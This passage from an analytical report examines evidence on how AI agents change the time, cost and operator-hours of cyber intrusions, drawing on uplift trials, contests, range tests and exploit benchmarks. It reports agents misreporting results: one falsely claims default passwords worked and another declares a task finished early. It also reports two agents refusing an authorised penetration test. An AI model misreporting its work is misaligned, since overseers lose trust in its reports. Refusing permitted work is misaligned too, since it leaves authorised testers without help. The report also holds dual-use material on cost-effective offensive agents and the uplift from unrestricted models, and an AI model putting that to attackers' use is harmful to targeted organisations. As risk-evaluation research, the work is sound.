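|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND trial (Aguirre and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with chatbots | No | Left out |
| RAND follow-up (Sperisen and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, with slight human help | None occurred |
| NeuroGrid (Hack The Box) | Yes | Yes, with agents | No | Left out |
| William & Mary and IBM | Not separated from chatbot users | Chatbots, plus an agent on five challenges | Yes | Charged the full time budget |
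| Schachner and Wachter | Not separated from AI users | One novice with an agent | No | Counted like successes |

Other studies did not test people working with AI agents, so they cannot show whether an operator gains speed by directing one. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares professionals with agents, and Dawson and colleagues compare agents with a platform's records of human users. UK AISI uses human times mainly to describe how hard its tasks are.

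### Chatbots in the RAND trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had participants attempt three complete attack chains. Those in the AI group could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant.

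The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence against an effect on speed, because the trial was too small to detect a moderate one. If about two-thirds of completion times lie within a factor of 2.7 of the typical time (a standard deviation of 1 in their natural logarithm), a study needs about 140 completers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold difference. The trial had only 78 or 79 participants per arm, including both novices and technical people, and not all of them completed a challenge. Detecting a 2.2-fold difference would take only about 25 completers per arm, so the nonsignificant result is a little more informative for novices.

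Both figures also include only participants who finished. On the easiest chain, completion rose with AI by 18 points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, so the mix of completers probably shifted more among novices. If the additional completers were mostly weaker novices, AI may have sped up novices who would have finished anyway by more than a factor of 2.2.

Persistence could bias the figure in the same direction. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI access worked partly by motivating people to continue an attack. Someone who would have quit after two hours without AI, but gets in after seven hours with it, adds a slow time to the AI arm but would have added no time to the other arm. Comparing restricted mean times for everyone who started would avoid both problems.

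Refusals also slowed the participants with AI access. Half of them had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The speed figures are for chatbots with safeguards, so someone using an unrestricted model of the same ability might have gained more.

Among people who finished in the trial, those using a 2025 chatbot tended to finish sooner, but the data don't establish by how much. The trial provides no evidence about people directing agents.

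### Claude Code on the same challenges

In the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge. It solved every challenge, so there were no agent failures to leave out.

Most participants in the trial did not finish a harder chain in the eight hours available, with or without a chatbot, while Claude Code needed less than one hour. As a rough comparison, the agent was more than eight times as fast as the typical participant if participants had the full eight hours for each chain. The factor is smaller if they had to divide the time among several challenges.

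Between the two studies, however, the models got newer, an agent replaced the chatbot, and human involvement nearly disappeared. The results don't show how much each change contributed. Neither study tested the combination that matters most for the team arm, the same participants directing Claude Code.

Chat logs from the William & Mary contest suggest that one reason an agent might be faster than a person with a chatbot is that it runs commands itself. When the chatbot proposed a command, users typically replied with the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions, so they were mostly passing text between the chatbot and the computer. At that pace, the exchanges in an attack with 100 commands would take 38 minutes, although part of that is the time the commands take to run.

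In one of the follow-up's runs, Sperisen and colleagues also saw a model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. A real attacker could benefit in the same way from a half-repaired network. But to measure time to compromise from the beginning, researchers have to reset the target before every run, or the later runs will look too fast.

### What do NeuroGrid's speed figures measure?

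At NeuroGrid, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, so the AI teams' results reflect people working with AI, not AI alone. Of these teams, 87 with AI agents and 441 human-only teams solved at least one challenge.

Hack The Box took the median solve time for each challenge among the teams that solved it. AI teams were 1.4 times as fast across all solving teams, 2.9 times as fast in the top 10%, and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%. The company, which sells security training, concluded in its report for security executives that AI speeds up the strongest practitioners most.

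Teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, although Hack The Box calls the comparison controlled. A group that has already built a working hacking agent probably differs from the average entrant in skill, preparation and motivation, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Some of the strongest people did not choose AI, though. The team that solved all 36 challenges was human-only, while the best AI team solved 32.

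Leaving out the failures has the opposite effect. On easy challenges, 20.1% of AI teams succeeded, compared with 5.9% of human-only teams. By the median solve time for each group, then, about 10% of all AI teams had solved the challenge, but only about 3% of human-only teams had. Suppose the overall ratio of 1.4 applied to such a challenge and every team's clock started when the contest opened. The AI teams would then have reached 10% in about 70% of the time that the human-only teams took to reach 3%. The AI teams must have reached 3% even earlier, so the ratio would be higher than 1.4 if both groups were compared at 3%.

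Hack The Box does not specify when the clock for a solve starts. In its annual contest for companies, it counts minutes from the start of the event. If it did the same for NeuroGrid, the figures would depend on how many challenges a team works on at once, and agents make it easy to work on several. A team that solves 36 challenges one after another, at one hour each, has a median solve time of 18.5 hours. A team that also spends an hour on each challenge but works on four at a time has a median of five hours. The second team looks 3.7 times as fast, close to the 4.1 reported for the top 5%, though it did not solve any single challenge faster.

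The top group was also small, with about six AI teams and 48 human-only teams if the top 5% is taken within each side. With six independent times, a 95% confidence interval for the median that assumes nothing about the distribution must run from the fastest team to the slowest. Having up to 36 challenges adds only limited information, because the same six teams supply all the times. If two or three of those teams shared one excellent agent, it could account for much of the result.

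Hack The Box sorted the teams by final rank, which already includes whatever AI contributed, rather than by skill measured beforehand. A team of average hackers with an outstanding agent would count as elite, so the increase from 1.4 to 4.1 is not enough to support Hack The Box's interpretation that AI's speed advantage grows with expertise. To test that, a study would have to measure skill first and then compare strong people with and without agents.

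Some of the increase may come from how the comparison treats failures. Across all teams, the AI side's solve rate was 3.2 times the human-only side's, averaged over challenges, so its solvers were a much less select group. In the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.69, so the two groups of solvers were more alike and the AI side was at less of a disadvantage. The speed ratio could therefore rise even if AI helped everyone equally.

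The speed figures include little data from the hardest challenges. Three of the 36 had no solves by AI teams, so they have no AI median and can't reduce the ratio, however quickly a human-only team solved them. NeuroGrid is good evidence that teams with agents got more solves and got them earlier. It is much weaker evidence that an agent makes a given team 1.4 times as fast on a given target, and the figure of 4.1 is too fragile to estimate that effect.

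### Contests that became faster over time

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* compares three years of the company's contest for corporate security teams, called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark since 2025. The median recorded solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The comparison does not separate teams with AI from teams without it, and the challenges, teams, preparation and tools all changed between years. Hack The Box considers AI a leading reason for the faster solves but acknowledges that the data cannot isolate a single cause.

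The timing of the fall does not fit an explanation based mainly on agents. Four-fifths of it came between the 2024 and 2025 contests, before Anthropic had released the models in RAND's follow-up. Registered agents also contributed little. In 2026, 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, and they submitted 4.2% of the flags. Even if all those flags came in the first half of the recorded solves, removing them would move the median by only about two percentiles. If AI did cause much of the fall, it must have done so mainly through people who used it under their own accounts.

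The median can also fall without anyone becoming faster. It covers only recorded solves, so a newcomer that solves two easy challenges on the first morning and then leaves will lower it. A team that solves a hard challenge on the last day will raise it, but a team that tries and fails isn't counted. The share of all entrants that had solved each challenge by each hour would be easier to interpret.

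*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the teams that least needed help in the 2026 contest were more likely to use agents. Agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams (68%), but in only 16 of the next 75 (21%). A simple comparison of teams with and without agents would therefore credit AI with skill that some of the teams already had. It would also miss any AI use that went through ordinary accounts.

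Results changed more abruptly in picoCTF, a student contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of the contest in *Skill or Shortcut?*. The median time from the contest's opening to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. No top-50 team finished the whole contest within 24 hours in 2021, but 18% of the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth did in 2026, and one team finished in less than eight hours.

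The share of teams that solved hard challenges roughly tripled, from between 5% and 7% to more than 18%, so the change cannot have been confined to a few teams. First-solve times alone would not show this, because a first solve is the fastest time among all entrants, nearly 3,000 teams in 2026. A few teams with good agents could bring it down to five minutes while everyone else worked at the old pace. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, but their data do not show whether each solve came from a person using a chatbot, a person using an agent, or an agent running almost unattended.

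The sudden break in 2026 fits the arrival of capable agents better than Hack The Box's series does. However, one series tracks the fastest team on each hard challenge, while the other tracks the middle of all solves by corporate teams. Neither series can be used to calculate by what factor an agent changes the time an operator needs.

### An agent against student teams

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* studied a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 people who competed, 41 joined the study and could use a chatbot that the researchers had built on Claude models, so the human teams are not a comparison group without AI. The researchers also ran four agents with three Claude models each and gave every agent up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination, a proprietary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points,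 which would have put it second among the human teams.

According to the paper, the agent needed roughly four hours of cumulative runtime, and its researchers conclude that an advanced agent can beat most human teams in about a fifth of the time. The method counts the time to the first success for each solved challenge. A strength of the method is that it also includes unsolved challenges, counting the full time budget for each.

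But the four hours do not match the agent's average times in the same paper. Multiplying the average for each category by its number of challenges gives a total of 14.7 hours, as does the same calculation by difficulty level. That is about three-fifths of the contest's length rather than the claimed one-fifth. The four hours may cover only the period up to the agent's last success, or only part of its work. For Claude Code with the same model, the total is between 3.9 and 5.2 hours, depending on the grouping. The one-fifth claim therefore seems about right for Claude Code, the runner-up among the agents, which scored 4,600 points, enough for third place.

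Even a correct total would be hard to compare with the students' 24 hours, because the agent's figure is summed runtime and theirs is elapsed time, including any hours after a team's last solve. Team members could also work on different challenges at once, so a team of three might have put in up to 72 hours. An operator could likewise have started the agent on all 17 challenges together and finished far sooner than the summed runtime suggests. A fair comparison would need the students' active hours.

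The remaining result is that the two best agents, with somewhere between four and 15 hours of runtime, scored at least as well as all but one or two of the student teams did in a day. The agents used models from 2025, and most of the students had little contest experience.

### One novice with an agent

The student in Schachner and Wachter's study, one of its two authors, had worked in IT for about six years but had never tried hacking. She attempted five challenges from an Austrian national contest using CAI, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are now old models. For comparison, 29 people who had tried the contest's challenges reported their times in a survey.

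| Challenge | Student with an agent | Average of survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| *CorpoFeed* | 7 hours | 1.78 hours |
| *Cyber-Gateway* | 1 hour | 0.83 hours |
| *Nokia* | 1 hour | 2.29 hours |
| *KDF_Dream* | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.25 hours |
| *60-seconds-to-flag* | 4 hours | 7.67 hours |

She was faster than the average on two challenges and slower on two, and did not solve the fifth. With only one participant, we can't tell what the agent contributed, because we don't know how long she would have taken without it. The survey respondents aren't a proper comparison group, because most were more experienced than she was and more than half used AI in their own work. The 3.25-hour average for *KDF_Dream* includes all four people who reported a time, but at most two of them solved it, so the respondents look faster than they were.

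The case is more useful as an example of how a person and an agent divide the work. On *CorpoFeed*, the agent could not operate a debugging tool correctly, so the student had to calculate a memory offset by hand. This was one reason the challenge took seven hours. Such help can turn a failure into a slow success, which raises the success rate but also lengthens the average successful attempt.

### Does a person make the agent faster?

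An agent that works alone can be quick at first and then get stuck. Anthropic entered Claude in an invitation-only contest that Airbnb held in June 2025 for about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first 60 minutes and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th. A human operator could hardly have improved Claude's first hour, but might have helped it solve considerably more over the next two days.

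In a small test in the William & Mary study, the researchers asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person guiding it. The agent and its helper solved two of them, which raised the score to 5,700 points and put them in first place.

In one of the two cases, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a system without a display. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to examine the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and later asked it to inspect more of the program, but left the rest of the work to the agent.

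The paper does not report how long the person spent on this or how long the two solves took, so its results support a claim about success but not about speed. The results also lack a control, because the agent did not get the same number of extra runs without a person. Another unassisted run might have solved one of the five.

Being faster than people alone is not enough to show that working together helps. Suppose the person and the agent from the earlier example with crossing curves attack each target at the same time, without sharing anything, and the first to get in stops the clock. If their chances are independent on each target, the share of targets still uncompromised is the product of the two separate shares:

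S_pair(t) = S_person(t) × S_agent(t).

After eight hours, the share of targets that neither has compromised is 40% × 50%, or 20%, so the pair has compromised 80%. The pair's restricted mean time is about 2.9 hours, compared with 4.25 for the agent and 5.24 for the person. The pair is much faster than either one alone, even though the two did not cooperate.

This product is a useful baseline for a study with all three arms. A team that does better than the baseline gains from cooperation, for example when a hint gets the agent out of a dead end. A team that does worse loses time because the person has to supervise the agent or follows it into a dead end. Researchers should calculate the baseline separately for each target, because targets that are hard for the agent are often hard for people too, and multiplying pooled curves would then make the baseline too high. NeuroGrid had no agents working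 alone, so it is impossible to tell whether its AI teams did better or worse than this baseline.

On some targets, the best current agents already succeed so often that a human operator could barely raise the success rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a practice network that follows many good defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median time was 42.6 hours, 2.8 times as long. AISI reported no human attempts, so these tests can't be used to compare either model with people.

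An operator directing GPT-6.2 Astra on this network could improve the result only by shortening the median time of 15.4 hours. Running several attempts in parallel might do that without any human skill. The fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attacker who started 12 at once could expect the first success after roughly five hours, if the runs did not interfere with each other. A person guiding a single run would have to make it almost three times as fast to match that.

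## What does a successful intrusion cost in money and operator time?

Published figures for an agent's cost per success run from less than $1 for a simple web attack to more than $400 for a hard exploit. Most cover only the cost of running the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) puts most models at $1 to $4 per solved Cybench challenge, not counting infrastructure or analysts' time. Claude Code solved all of RAND's challenges for less than $20. An operator paid $60 an hour who spends 20 minutes on such an attack adds another $20, so the costs researchers leave out can easily exceed those they report.

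### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* compared the costs of ten professionals and several AI agents looking for weaknesses in the same live network, a university computer science network with about 8,000 machines. The best agent was ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built. It directs a changing group of sub-agents and tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. According to the abstract, ARTEMIS made nine valid findings, 82% of its submissions were valid, and "certain" variants cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

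Those figures describe two versions of the agent. The version that made nine valid findings combined models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. The $18 version ran only on GPT-5 and made six valid findings, and 55% of its submissions were valid.

Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten, to match the time they asked the professionals to work. Each version's cost in the table is its average hourly rate multiplied by ten. The professionals' cost is calculated as if each worked exactly ten hours at $60 an hour, which corresponds to the average US salary for the job.

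| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with several models | Ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ten hours | $182 | $590 | $6,000 |
| Findings submitted | 11 | 11 | 71 |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 69 |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 |
| Same, with an hour of checking per submission | $140 | $139 | $149 |

The GPT-5 version cost about a third as much per valid finding as the professionals, and the version with several models cost about three-quarters as much. Dividing the whole 16-hour bill by the same findings raises the costs to $49 and $105, which makes the version with several models more expensive than the professionals. The comparison depends just as much on the price of human work. The researchers actually paid each professional a flat $2,000, or $290 per valid finding.

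The last row adds the cost of false findings. Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions were invalid, including one duplicate. ARTEMIS once reported that default passwords had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page. If a person needs an hour to check each submission, the cost difference between people and agents almost disappears. With 15 minutes per check, the costs are $58, $84 and $102. An attacker can often test a login in seconds, so the row without checking is closer to an attacker's costs. A company that hires a penetration tester (someone who attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses) needs a reliable report, so its costs are closer to the last row.

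A valid finding is also not always an intrusion, since some findings show only that a server is leaking information. The GPT-5 version made two findings that the researchers rated critical, at an average cost of $91 each, and the version with several models made five, at $118 each. The GPT-5 version's cost advantage is therefore much smaller per critical finding than per hour.

An hourly rate can mislead in other ways. OpenAI's agent Codex declared the task finished on this network in less than 20 minutes, so its total cost would have been small even at a high hourly rate. ARTEMIS ran almost three sub-agents at once on average, so each hour of its running time included nearly three hours of agent work. Of three other agents, two refused the task and one stalled early, and none found anything.

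The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Without that approval, which a real attacker would not have, some of the attacks would have failed or taken longer.

### Ten web challenges with a known target

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, measured cost per success directly. The companies built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real case, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. Every model solved the same nine challenges. Including the cost of failed runs, a success cost less than $1 on six of them and between $1 and $10 on the other three.

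The agents solved the three costlier challenges in 30% to 60% of runs. Each run cost about $2, so each success cost about $3.30 to $6.70. An attacker who can retry unnoticed would need only a few runs to succeed.

*AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (Goldman, 2026) contrasts less than $50 in model costs with nearly $100,000 for human researchers. The human figure seems to come from bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report a weakness. The bounties listed for eight of the challenges add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the one that no agent solved. But a bounty reflects how much damage the weakness could do, rather than the cost of finding it. It also has to compensate researchers for all the searches that find nothing, whereas the agents started at a website that they knew had a weakness.

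Wages would give a better comparison. An experienced penetration tester solved the challenges before the agents did, but the write-up does not report how long this took. If the tester had needed an hour for each of the nine challenges that the agents solved, the work would have cost $540 at $60 an hour. One success on each of the nine cost at most $36 in total with the agents. The tester would still have cost at least 15 times as much as the agents, but not 2,000 times as much.

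The agents did worse when they had to choose their own targets. Wiz and Irregular gave them the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere on it. Each success then cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and the agents no longer solved all nine challenges. They jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, whereas the human tester concentrated on promising leads.

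The earlier attacker who would accept any target paid less because they already knew which network was easy, while these agents had to spend money to find out. Even so, the agents' search was unusually short because the domain was full of deliberately vulnerable sites. If only one website in 100 had a weakness that the agent could exploit, and the agent spent $2 on each before moving on, a success would cost about $200. Wiz and Irregular warn that scanning large numbers of targets requires a different calculation.

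Wiz and Irregular's prices cover running the models, but not building an agent, adapting it to a target or paying the person who directs it. The tests ran on Irregular's own harness, so an attacker without a comparable one would have to build or obtain it first. The flags also removed the work of checking whether an attack had succeeded. Wiz and Irregular observed that without a flag, agents reported more false findings and exaggerated the importance of minor ones.

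### What does the next step into a network cost?

Longer attacks make the token budget a much larger part of the cost. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models on two practice networks. The larger one, a simulated company called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to attack. Progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased it by up to 59%. AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

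In symbols, the average number of completed steps is

s = a + b × log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of tokens, a is a constant, and b is the number of steps gained each time the budget grows tenfold. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. If the 59% gain applies to this model, b is 5.8 and the average with 100 million tokens is 15.6 steps. This fits the average of 16 in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a post from April 2026.

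Under this formula, each further step multiplies total tokens by 10^(1/5.8), or about 1.49. An agent that has used 10 million tokens needs about 5 million more for its next step. After 100 million tokens, the next step takes 49 million, nearly eight times the average of 6.4 million for the steps so far.

At $1 per million tokens, the 100-million-token attack would cost $100, and its next step another $49. That price is roughly in line with *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a third-party summary of tests by AISI and Irregular, which gives a maximum of $60 for a run with a budget of 50 million tokens. For the average run to complete all 32 steps, Opus 4.6 would need about 67 billion tokens, or $67,000. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data and treats all steps as equally hard, so the exact figure means little, but it shows that a bigger budget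 alone would be a very expensive way to complete the attack.

Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, needed far fewer tokens per success than Opus 4.6. In April, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. That is at most 333 million tokens per success, about a two-hundredth of the extrapolated figure for Opus 4.6. According to a later AISI post, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which lowers the maximum to 167 million. The savings in dollars may be smaller, because stronger models can cost more per token.

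The comparison with human experts is uncertain. AISI's paper estimates that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, and the April post estimates 20. At $60 an hour, each takeover would cost $840 to $1,200 if the expert never failed.

The 59% gain is in steps, not in successful attacks. An agent that stops at step 16 has not taken over the network, so if compromise is defined as takeover, the additional 90 million tokens produced no compromise. If an early foothold is enough, an attacker would do better to split the 100 million tokens across ten networks. Some narrower tasks also need large budgets. UK AISI found that agents solved around 8% of the narrower tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. A study with a low token cap would miss these successes, and its cost per success would cover only the cheaper targets.

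The newest results are on Zero Energy, the harder practice network that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports an estimated $50 of compute for the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If cost grows in proportion to running time, a run of the median length, 15.4 hours, would cost about $145. Since every run succeeded, the cost per success includes no failed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

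At these prices, an attacker who ran 12 attempts in parallel might pay about four times as much to finish in a third of the time. If the attacker stopped them all at the first success, they would have used about 64 hours of running time. At the fastest run's rate of about $9.40 an hour, that would cost $600 instead of $145.

Both Zero Energy figures are probably too low for a real attack, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) found that requiring successes to also be discreet raised the cost per success by a factor of 1.7 for the model GLM 5.2, from $0.31 to $0.54, and by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

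### Exploits per $1,000

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may give attackers a cheaper alternative to the leading closed models. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 tasks. In each task, the agent must turn a known software weakness and an input that triggers it into a working exploit. This is only one part of an intrusion, since an attacker also has to find a system with that weakness.

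Wang and colleagues built a harness that divides the work into stages and explores several approaches in parallel. They ran it with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and compared the results with published ones for closed models in OpenAI's Codex. Their measure is

exploits per $1,000 = (1,000 / average cost per task) × (exploits / 869).

| Model | Tasks run | Exploits | Average cost per task | Exploits per $1,000 | Cost per exploit on the tasks run |
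|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, new harness | 225 | 79 | $4.80 | 18.9 | $14 |
| GLM-5.3, new harness | 485 | 157 | $20.91 | 8.6 | $65 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 869 | 129 | $35.43 | 4.2 | $239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 869 | 293 | $147 | 2.3 | $436 |

The ranking by cost is almost the reverse of the ranking by number of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol produced by far the most exploits, but at a higher cost per exploit than any other model in the table. An attacker who can use any of the 869 weaknesses would choose GLM-5.2, but one who needs a particular exploit might have to pay for GPT-5.6 Sol.

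To save money, security experts on the team selected a subset of the benchmark for each open-weight model, and the remaining tasks are counted in the formula as failures. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, which is true for success, but they also assume that the missing tasks would have cost no more on average than the ones they ran. Hard tasks often cost more because failed attempts tend to run longer. Even so, if all the missing tasks had failed, GLM-5.2 would have kept its advantage over GPT-5.5 until they cost about $28 each, almost six times the average. For GLM-5.3 the figure is $71, or 3.4 times the average.

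The last column leaves out the missing tasks, which makes the open-weight models look even cheaper. That comparison is fair only if the selected tasks were as hard as the rest, which nobody outside the team can assume. The results also don't isolate the effect of open weights, because the closed models ran in a different harness. GPT-5.5 might produce more exploits per dollar in the new harness.

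The costs are based on the model companies' prices and exclude the wages of the experts who wrote the harness's security knowledge. On 40 selected tasks, GLM-5.3 with that knowledge produced 30 exploits at an average cost of $8.61 per task, or $11 per exploit. Without it, the model produced 24 exploits at $26 each. Whether the saving of about $15 per exploit covers the experts' wages depends on how many exploits an attacker wants. If writing the material took 100 hours at $60 an hour, for example, the saving would cover the $6,000 in wages after about 400 exploits.

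Parallel work saved money too. When Wang and colleagues turned it off, the number of exploits fell from 30 to 18 and the cost of each rose from $11 to $31. The average time to success increased by only 7%, but that average seems to include only solved tasks, so it leaves out the 12 that the agent no longer solved.

### How many operator-hours does a success take?

Low model costs make human attention the larger expense in many attacks, but few of these studies measured it. In the ARTEMIS study, the agents saved little or no human time if supervision counts. A member of the research team watched them throughout and could stop them at any moment. Counting that person's time over the ten scored hours gives 1.7 operator-hours per valid finding for the GPT-5 version and 1.1 for the version with several models, compared with about 1.4 for the human professionals.

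The observers were there to prevent damage, however, not to help with the attack, so an attacker who doesn't care about damage could leave the agents alone for most of those hours. The professionals' figure may also overstate their active work, because some of them started automated scans and came back later for the results. Operator-hours for ARTEMIS could therefore range from nearly zero to about the same as for a professional, depending on how much supervision its user wants.

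Supervising an agent can also take more time than it saves. Wiz Research and Irregular describe an investigation into how an intruder had entered a customer's server. An agent worked on it for about an hour, made some 500 tool calls and found nothing. A human investigator who had watched the agent then started afresh and found the way in after about five minutes. The success therefore took anywhere from little more than 5 minutes of human attention to about 65, depending on how much of the hour the investigator spent watching. The agent had started with partial results from an earlier search and stayed too close to them, so this single case may reflect how the agent was briefed more than how agents perform in general.

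Among the team-arm studies in the previous section, Schachner and Wachter's case study comes closest to measuring operator-hours per success. Their student spent 23 hours on five challenges and solved four, which is 5.75 hours per success, or $345 at $60 an hour. Excluding the ten hours she spent on the unsolved challenge would lower the figure to 3.25 hours. The recorded hours do not separate active work from waiting for the agent. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid results include solve times but not the hours that team members worked, so they give no comparable figure.

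A real campaign suggests a larger saving. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the first reported large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. This is good evidence that real attackers, not just researchers, can hand over most of an operation to agents, but it does not establish how many hours they saved.

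Suppose a campaign would take a group 100 hours without AI. If agents take over 80% to 90% of that work, people spend 10 to 20 hours. But agents also try many things that people would not have bothered with. If the total work grows fivefold, the 10% to 20% left to people is 50 to 100 hours, so the group saves half its time at best and possibly none. The group may well attack more targets in those hours, but then the saving has to be calculated per compromised target.

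The percentage also depends on the unit of work. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions, and an agent performs 900 of them in an hour. A person performs the other 100, mostly decisions and checks, at three minutes each. The agent has then done 90% of the actions but only one of the six hours of work.

If a campaign takes a fixed amount of work, raising the AI's share from 80% to 90% halves the work left for people, so the same group could run twice as many campaigns. To convert the share into operator-hours per success, Anthropic would need to know how long the operators worked, including time away from its model, and how many targets they compromised.

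## When does faster compromise raise risk more than a higher success rate?

When an attacker already succeeds nearly every time, further improvement barely raises the success rate. With a constant hazard h and a session limit L, the success rate is 1 − e^(−hL). The table shows the effect of AI doubling the hazard for a strong attacker (hL = 3) and a weak one (hL = 0.1) in eight-hour sessions.

| | Success rate | Success rate, hazard doubled | Restricted mean time | Restricted mean time, hazard doubled |
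|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker | 95.0% | 99.8% | 2.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Weak attacker | 9.5% | 18.1% | 7.6 hours | 7.3 hours |

The strong attacker's success rate rises by less than five percentage points, while the restricted mean time nearly halves. For the weak attacker, the success rate nearly doubles and the mean time falls by only about 20 minutes. A study with 90% power would need more than 200 attempts per arm to detect the strong attacker's gain from success rates alone, but only about 45 per arm if it compared survival curves. The survival comparison needs 88 compromises in total, and nearly every attempt ends in one.

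GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have already reached this ceiling on the Zero Energy practice network, so only their times separate them.

Getting in after 1.3 hours instead of 2.5 raises the risk to the victim only if someone would have stopped the attacker between those times. The faster attack also leaves the attacker more time for other targets.

### A race against the defender

Suppose the defender detects and evicts the attacker, or patches the weakness, at a constant rate d. Both clocks start with the attack, and whoever finishes first wins. The race is still undecided at time t with probability e^(−(h+d)t), so the attacker's chance of winning is

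∫₀^∞ h × e^(−(h+d)t) dt = h/(h + d).

| Defender's average time | Attacker wins | Attacker wins, hazard doubled |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the attacker's | 9% | 17% |
| Same as the attacker's | 50% | 67% |
| Ten times the attacker's | 91% | 95% |

Doubling the attacker's hazard always doubles its odds of winning, h/d, but raises its probability of winning by at most about 17 percentage points. The gain is largest when the two sides are close to evenly matched. It is small when the defender is ten times slower, because the attacker would usually have won anyway.

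Some targets may be out of the attacker's reach however long the attack lasts. If a share q of targets is within reach, the attacker's chance of winning is q × h/(h + d), and q is also the success rate in a long session without a defender. Raising q from 50% to 60% multiplies the attacker's wins by 1.2, whatever the defender does. Doubling the hazard h increases wins by more than this if the defender takes, on average, less than twice as long as the attacker did before the doubling, and by less if the defender is slower.

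The agent and the person whose survival curves cross show the same trade-off. The agent is faster but never compromises more than half its targets. Here the person can keep trying indefinitely.

| Defender's average time | Agent wins | Person wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 47% | 48% |
| 24 hours | 49% | 73% |
| No defender | 50% | 100% |

The faster attacker is therefore more dangerous on any network whose defender reacts in less than about eight hours on average, while the person is more dangerous against slower defenders. A test without a defender gives the same ranking as the last row if it runs long enough.

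### Patch windows

Patches often arrive on a schedule rather than at a constant rate. If a patch closes the weakness a fixed time W after the attack begins, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − e^(−hW), the earlier formula with the patch window in place of the session limit. Doubling the hazard h increases this chance most when it starts at 50%, raising it to 75%.

If an attack always takes about the same time, it succeeds only when that time fits within the window. With seven days until the patch, cutting the attack time from ten days to five turns certain failure into certain success, but cutting it from five days to one changes nothing. This fixed-time assumption may fit AI agents better, at least on easy targets, since the models that attacked one vulnerable machine 100 times each mostly needed a nearly fixed number of steps.

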